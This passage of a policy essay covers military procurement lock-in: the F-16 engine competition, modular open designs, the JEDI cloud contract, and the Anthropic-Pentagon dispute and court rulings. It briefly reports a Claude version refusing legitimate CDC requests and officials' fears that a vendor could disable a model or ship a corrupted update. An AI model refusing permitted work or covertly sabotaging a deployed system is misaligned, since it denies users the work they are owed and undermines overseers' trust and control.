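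The 2026 defence act already requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the test office to do its legal duties, but the lawmakers argue that the Pentagon has not complied. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* reports that the office has usually agreed when Congress asked it to oversee a particular programme, so members could ask for Maven by name if it is not already on the office's oversight list. They may have to, because the 1983 law applies at the decision to begin full production, and a licence that grows from hundreds of users to 100,000 may never reach such a decision. The auditors suggested that Congress consider explicitly requiring oversight of fast-track and classified programmes.

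Asking for reports is the easiest step Congress can take, and the least likely to change anything. It required 500 from the Pentagon in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020. According to Fortune (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, says AI now drafts some reports that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. That is probably a sensible use of the software, but Congress is unlikely to learn when to stop paying for a programme from a report that nobody needed to think about.

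The test office's annual report is different, because it contains findings that programme managers would sometimes prefer to keep quiet, and journalists read it. By 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed every unclassified edition from the office's website. The new majority could make next year's funding conditional on restoring them, at almost no cost.

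## Contracts and designs that allow replacement

Congress can cap or withhold a programme's money, but officers who rely on a system usually want to keep it. A ministry can let them keep it and still be free to change suppliers later. It might pay a second firm to make a substitute, control the technical interfaces a new supplier would need, or write the terms for leaving the supplier into the first contract. These measures all cost money early on, and the ministry may never use them.

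### Two makers of fighter engines

In the 1970s the US Air Force bought the same engine, Pratt & Whitney's F100, for both its new fighters, the F-15 and the F-16. The engine was light and powerful, but it sometimes stalled in flight, and its turbine parts wore out early. These faults were most dangerous in the F-16, which has only one engine. Air Force officials thought the company was slow to fix them unless the government paid, and they had no other supplier.

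From 1979 the Air Force funded a rival engine from General Electric, which developed it from the engine of the B-1 bomber. President Carter had cancelled the bomber, leaving the company with a well-tested design and almost no aircraft to use it in. In February 1984 the Air Force announced that General Electric would supply about three-quarters of the next year's fighter engines and Pratt & Whitney the rest. It then decided the split again each year. Both firms received some orders even in a bad year, which kept both production lines open, and each could win a larger share by offering a lower price, a longer warranty or a more reliable engine.

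The Government Accountability Office later cited Air Force figures that put the savings from the first four years of competition over F-16 engines at nearly 30 per cent on buying the engines, about 16 per cent on running them and about 21 per cent overall. The Air Force had championed the competition and measured the savings against its own forecast of costs without it, so the true figures may be lower. Pratt & Whitney had also begun work on a more durable engine before it lost any orders.

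A second maker has to design a product, equip a factory and supply its own spare parts. Suppose, with invented figures, that this costs $600 million and that competition takes 15 per cent off an engine priced at $4 million. The buyer saves $600,000 an engine and breaks even after 1,000 engines. Splitting the order also slows learning. If each doubling of output cuts the cost of the next engine by 10 per cent, the last engine from a firm that builds half the order costs about 11 per cent more than the last engine from a firm that builds all of it. Competition has to offset at least that increase before the buyer gains anything.

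The Air Force also could not swap engines freely. Later F-16s had an engine bay that could take either make, but General Electric's engine needed a larger air intake to reach full power, so most aircraft kept the make they were built for. The competition affected new orders but changed the existing fleet little.

The Pentagon planned two engines for the F-35 as well, then decided in 2006 that one was enough. Congress kept paying for the second, from General Electric and Rolls-Royce. Government auditors estimated in 2007 that competition would repay the remaining investment if it saved 10 to 12 per cent, well below the savings the Air Force had reported for the F-16. Defense Secretary Robert Gates thought these savings were speculative, while the $2.9 billion needed to finish the engine was certain. The engine's supporters included House Speaker John Boehner, whose Ohio district was near a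 General Electric plant. The House voted against it anyway in February 2011, and the Pentagon ended the contract that April, after spending about $3 billion.

In 2023 the Air Force wanted more power and cooling for the F-35. It chose to have Pratt & Whitney upgrade the existing engine instead of buying a new type, partly because of cost and partly because the new type would not fit the Marines' version. Gates may still have been right to oppose the rival engine, since nobody can know how much it would have saved. But by 2023 there was no second engine in production to compare prices with.

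### Connections that the buyer controls

An engine bay is a simple interface. If another firm knows its dimensions, mountings and fuel connections, it can design an engine to fit. In a modular open design, engineers divide a weapon into parts with published connections, so that the buyer of an aircraft, for example, can replace its radar or computer without redesigning the rest.

In December 2016 Congress passed a law requiring major weapons programmes that passed their first formal milestones after 1 January 2019 to use a modular open design "to the maximum extent practicable". In January 2025 the Government Accountability Office reported that 14 of the 20 programmes it reviewed had adopted the approach at least in part. Officials from some of the others told the auditors that it would add cost and time. Most programmes had left important elements out of their plans, such as how they would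 check that the connections met the standard. Officials had generally not worked out whether the benefits would exceed the costs, because Pentagon policy did not explicitly require them to.

This is a weak test of the idea, since the auditors counted plans and few of the programmes had yet replaced a part. Programme managers are reluctant because they pay for an open interface during design and answer for any delay, while the savings appear years later under somebody else. The replacement rule has the same problem of short time horizons. Wording such as "maximum extent practicable" also lets managers decide how much is practicable. Like the law on cost overruns, this law was written with weapons in mind and may never apply to a commercial software licence.

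An interface is of little use without the data behind it. Under US rules, the government normally gets unlimited rights to technical data if it paid for all of the development. If it shared the cost, it can normally give the data to a competitor for government work, and after five years its rights become unlimited. If the company paid, the government gets much narrower rights. It can ask for more, but the price depends on when it asks. Before a contract award, several bidders want to win, and the government can require each to quote a price for the data as an option to take up later. After the award, only one company has the data, as the Air Force discovered with the F-35.

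For Maven, the most valuable data would be the records that analysts have built up and the links between them. A contract could require Palantir to hand over a complete copy in a documented format. The Pentagon could then test this once a year by paying a rival to load one command's copy and do a few real tasks with it. The time this took would directly measure *S(t)*, the switching cost, which for Maven is currently a guess.

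### One cloud supplier, then four

The Pentagon once planned to give most of its cloud computing to a single company through the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Officials argued in 2018 that one supplier would be simpler to secure and quicker to use, because holding a competition for every order takes time. Rival firms objected that the winner would be almost impossible to replace.

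Microsoft won the Pentagon's JEDI cloud-computing contract in October 2019. Amazon sued, alleging that President Trump's hostility towards it had tainted the award, and in February 2020 a judge halted the work. On 6 July 2021 the Pentagon cancelled the contract, saying that its needs had changed and the technology had moved on. It also faced a lawsuit that was unlikely to end soon. In December 2022 it signed replacement contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which compete for individual orders.

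Cancelling JEDI was easy because the judge had stopped the work before military users moved onto it. The Pentagon mainly lost time, with more than four years passing between the first call for bids and the new contract. Had Amazon sued later, or not at all, officials might have reached the same view of single suppliers only after thousands of applications were running on Microsoft's machines.

Having four suppliers on the contract gives an office a choice when it places an order, but helps much less afterwards. The Navy could not move the system it had built on Microsoft's Azure service without rebuilding it, even though Microsoft's competitors were available under the same contract.

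### Several models, one platform

The Pentagon bought AI models in much the same way. In mid-2025 it made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but until the ban in February 2026 only Claude was known to be on its classified networks. An AI company with a contract but no security approval provides little competition. Pratt & Whitney, by contrast, had a real competitor, because General Electric's engine had flown in an F-16 more than three years before the Air Force ordered it.

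The Pentagon has since replaced Claude with models from several companies. On 5 June 2026, President Trump made this approach general policy in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), addressed to the defence secretary and the heads of other security agencies. The memorandum calls for "rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors", as quoted in The Executive Brief's *Trump signs NSPM-11*. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), lists the memorandum's aims as adopting AI faster, adapting commercial and open-source products, and keeping systems controllable and people accountable.

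Agencies must also guarantee, by contract or other means, that no vendor can disable, degrade or modify a fielded system without federal knowledge and approval, according to a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft. That would protect a headquarters from losing a model during an operation. But approving every change takes staff and time, so a force that applies the rule strictly may run older models than its rivals.

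Another provision could work against the call for multiple vendors. Agency heads must end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the administration's policy, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). Few companies can build the most advanced models, so each exclusion leaves the others with less competition.

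Britain's AI Model Arena could show its ministry how much better a rival model is, which is *g* in the replacement rule. The three-year limit in the ministry's faster purchasing route provides a natural date for that comparison. Goussac and Boulanin add that Britain has put new checks at the start of programmes, where experts advise on decisions and an Integration Design Authority oversees how the parts fit together. They think that Britain, like the United States, has yet to resolve the tension between buying quickly and buying responsibly.

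None of this removes the dependence on a platform. If Maven offers its users four models, the Pentagon can bargain with each model's maker, but it still has to use the models through software that one company, Palantir, owns and updates. Palantir's engineers decide how well each model connects to the data, and a poor connection may make a good model look bad. Each additional model also makes the platform more useful and therefore harder to leave.

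The Pentagon could also second-source the platform. Suppose it paid $75 million a year, an invented figure, to keep a rival running at one command. Over five years that would cost $375 million, about 4 per cent of the $9.6 billion it plans to request for the programme that pays for Maven. If only half of the $9.6 billion reaches Palantir, the rival would pay for itself by cutting Palantir's price by about 8 per cent, much less than the Air Force claimed for engines. The saving might easily not materialise, though. Commands need to share one picture of a battle, and a command on a different platform might miss part of it unless the two platforms exchanged data well. Getting them to exchange data well would be the best test of whether the interfaces are open.

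### What to ask for before signing

Goussac and Boulanin focus more on lawful and responsible use than on lock-in, but much of their advice would also make suppliers easier to replace. They recommend that states change their purchasing procedures so that commitments on responsible AI affect requirements and contracts from the start. They also recommend that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, documentation and testing methods, and discuss procurement in international talks on military AI, where most of the attention has gone to how armies use the technology.

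The second recommendation matters most here. If a ministry publishes the error rate it will accept and the test it will use, a newcomer can build to that standard and show that it has met it. A ministry with vague expectations tends to end up defining them by what the incumbent's product already does. Goussac and Boulanin see a similar danger in working closely with industry, which can let companies shape military requirements. They want officials to ask whether a task needs AI at all, and to remain able to check suppliers' claims using their own experts or trusted outside evaluators.

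In the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), Anke Allenhöfer, a German reserve officer and counsel at a defence technology company, proposes making compliance with the laws of war a condition of bidding. She would also award extra marks for qualities such as traceability, so that companies that invest in them are more likely to win. Her proposed contracts would require suppliers to undergo new legal reviews when updates change a system significantly, and to make the changes that reviewers require. She recommends these terms because architecture and training data are hard to change once engineers have settled them.

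Purchasing offices could score bids on ease of replacement in the same way as on traceability. A bidder might earn marks for a tested export of its data or for fixed prices on handover help. The marks would have to be large enough to affect which bid wins, because suppliers gain little from making it easy to leave, and a purchasing office under pressure to deliver by the end of the year has little reason to insist on it.

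### When the supplier sets limits

Suppliers can also choose not to renew a contract. In 2018, while Google was working on image recognition for Project Maven, several thousand of its employees signed a letter demanding that it leave the business of war, and some resigned. That June, the company said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

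Maven was about a year old, and other companies could write similar software, so Google's exit changed who did the work but had little visible effect on what the military got. A company's managers can also reverse its refusal. Google joined the shared cloud contract in 2022, dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, and later supplied the first model on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal.

Anthropic stayed and tried to keep limits in its contract. Judge Rita Lin recounts this in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026 the company's terms for defence users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the terms, because Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's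 requests to Claude and had no technical way to block them.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead, and on 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered similar wording to be added to every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

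The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and their appointees decide how the country fights, and that a supplier should not hold a veto. Emil Michael, who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had told him at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. If they did propose that, his objection was strong, because no commander would want a combat decision to wait for a phone call to a company. Michael also wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during operations, that it was negotiating through the press, and that one of its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

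Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors did not raise them. He threatened that if the company did not give way within three days, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or force it to provide Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to serve national needs. Lin later counted it against the government that these threats contradicted each other by treating Anthropic as both dangerous and indispensable.

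Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth signed formal designations. The next day Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief that Hegseth had relied on two laws, which the company had to challenge in different courts.

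| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 provision on military information systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk must come from | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| First decision | 26 March: blocked the government's measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main decision | 27 August: ruled the designation unlawful | 25 September: upheld the designation, 2–1 |
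| Next step | Government's appeal still open in October | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not reach, change or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. The government's lawyers then argued that the company might instead supply a corrupted new version. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so their remaining argument was that they could not trust Anthropic.

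The judge cancelled the designation and barred the government from enforcing Trump's and Hegseth's orders, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. She did not order anyone to buy Claude, and the Pentagon remained free to choose its supplier and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

In Washington, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao gave the defence secretary's judgement much more weight. In April the court had said it was weighing financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use as a security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over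 Claude Supply Label* (2026). Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail, Reuters reported. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that she had sharply criticized Hegseth's decision at the May hearing.

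Katsas's worry has some basis, since a commercial version of Claude refused some legitimate requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. But Anthropic fixed that problem, and the Pentagon was using a separate version built for national security work. The fear of a corrupted update is partly addressed by testing, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers do before approving any new model. Nobody can be sure of finding every hidden fault, but the same is true of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

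Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. Anthropic's petition argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, says in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves other contractors unsure what might count as a risk. That uncertainty is also a practical problem for the Pentagon, since companies that fear a blacklisting may not bid.

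In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (20 November 2026), Morse expects the full court to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. Until the court acts, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them. The California judgment still prevents the government from enforcing Trump's order to the other agencies or Hegseth's ban on unrelated business with Anthropic.

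### Whether contracts should set military policy

Much of the argument depends on whether Anthropic's limits concerned what its model could do safely or what the government should be allowed to do with it. Amodei's point about autonomous weapons concerned safety. It was like a manufacturer's warning that a crane cannot safely lift more than ten tonnes, which nobody calls a veto over construction. On surveillance, he also objected to what the government might do with a model that worked well, which voters did not choose him to decide.

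Joel Thayer makes the government's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but he thinks the armed forces cannot plan around a critical supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product. The problem grows with the number of suppliers. If four model makers each set their own limits, a planner would have to know what each model may be used for, and switching models could suddenly make a routine task forbidden.

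Anthropic's defenders can reply that the Pentagon signed the contract voluntarily. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance while the two limits were in force. In February it could have let the agreement lapse and bought from another company, as it eventually did. The designation went further because it affected Anthropic's other customers. It also limited the Pentagon's choices, because a buyer that has banned a company cannot easily return when that company has the better product. By April the government was already discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model, and news reports that Lin cited said the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

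Supplier contracts, though, have a poor record of restraining the military. When Google left and when Anthropic was removed, the Pentagon found other companies willing to do the work. Contract restrictions are often secret, expire with the agreement and apply to only one firm's product. A statute would apply to every supplier, which is an argument for the limits in the Senate's draft defence bill rather than relying on a company's conscience.

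The "any lawful use" clause that replaced Anthropic's limits also sets policy by contract. It makes the law the only limit, but the main American rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is only a Pentagon policy. In June Crowell & Moring expected the department to update the directive soon, and a supplier under such a contract would have no say in the change.
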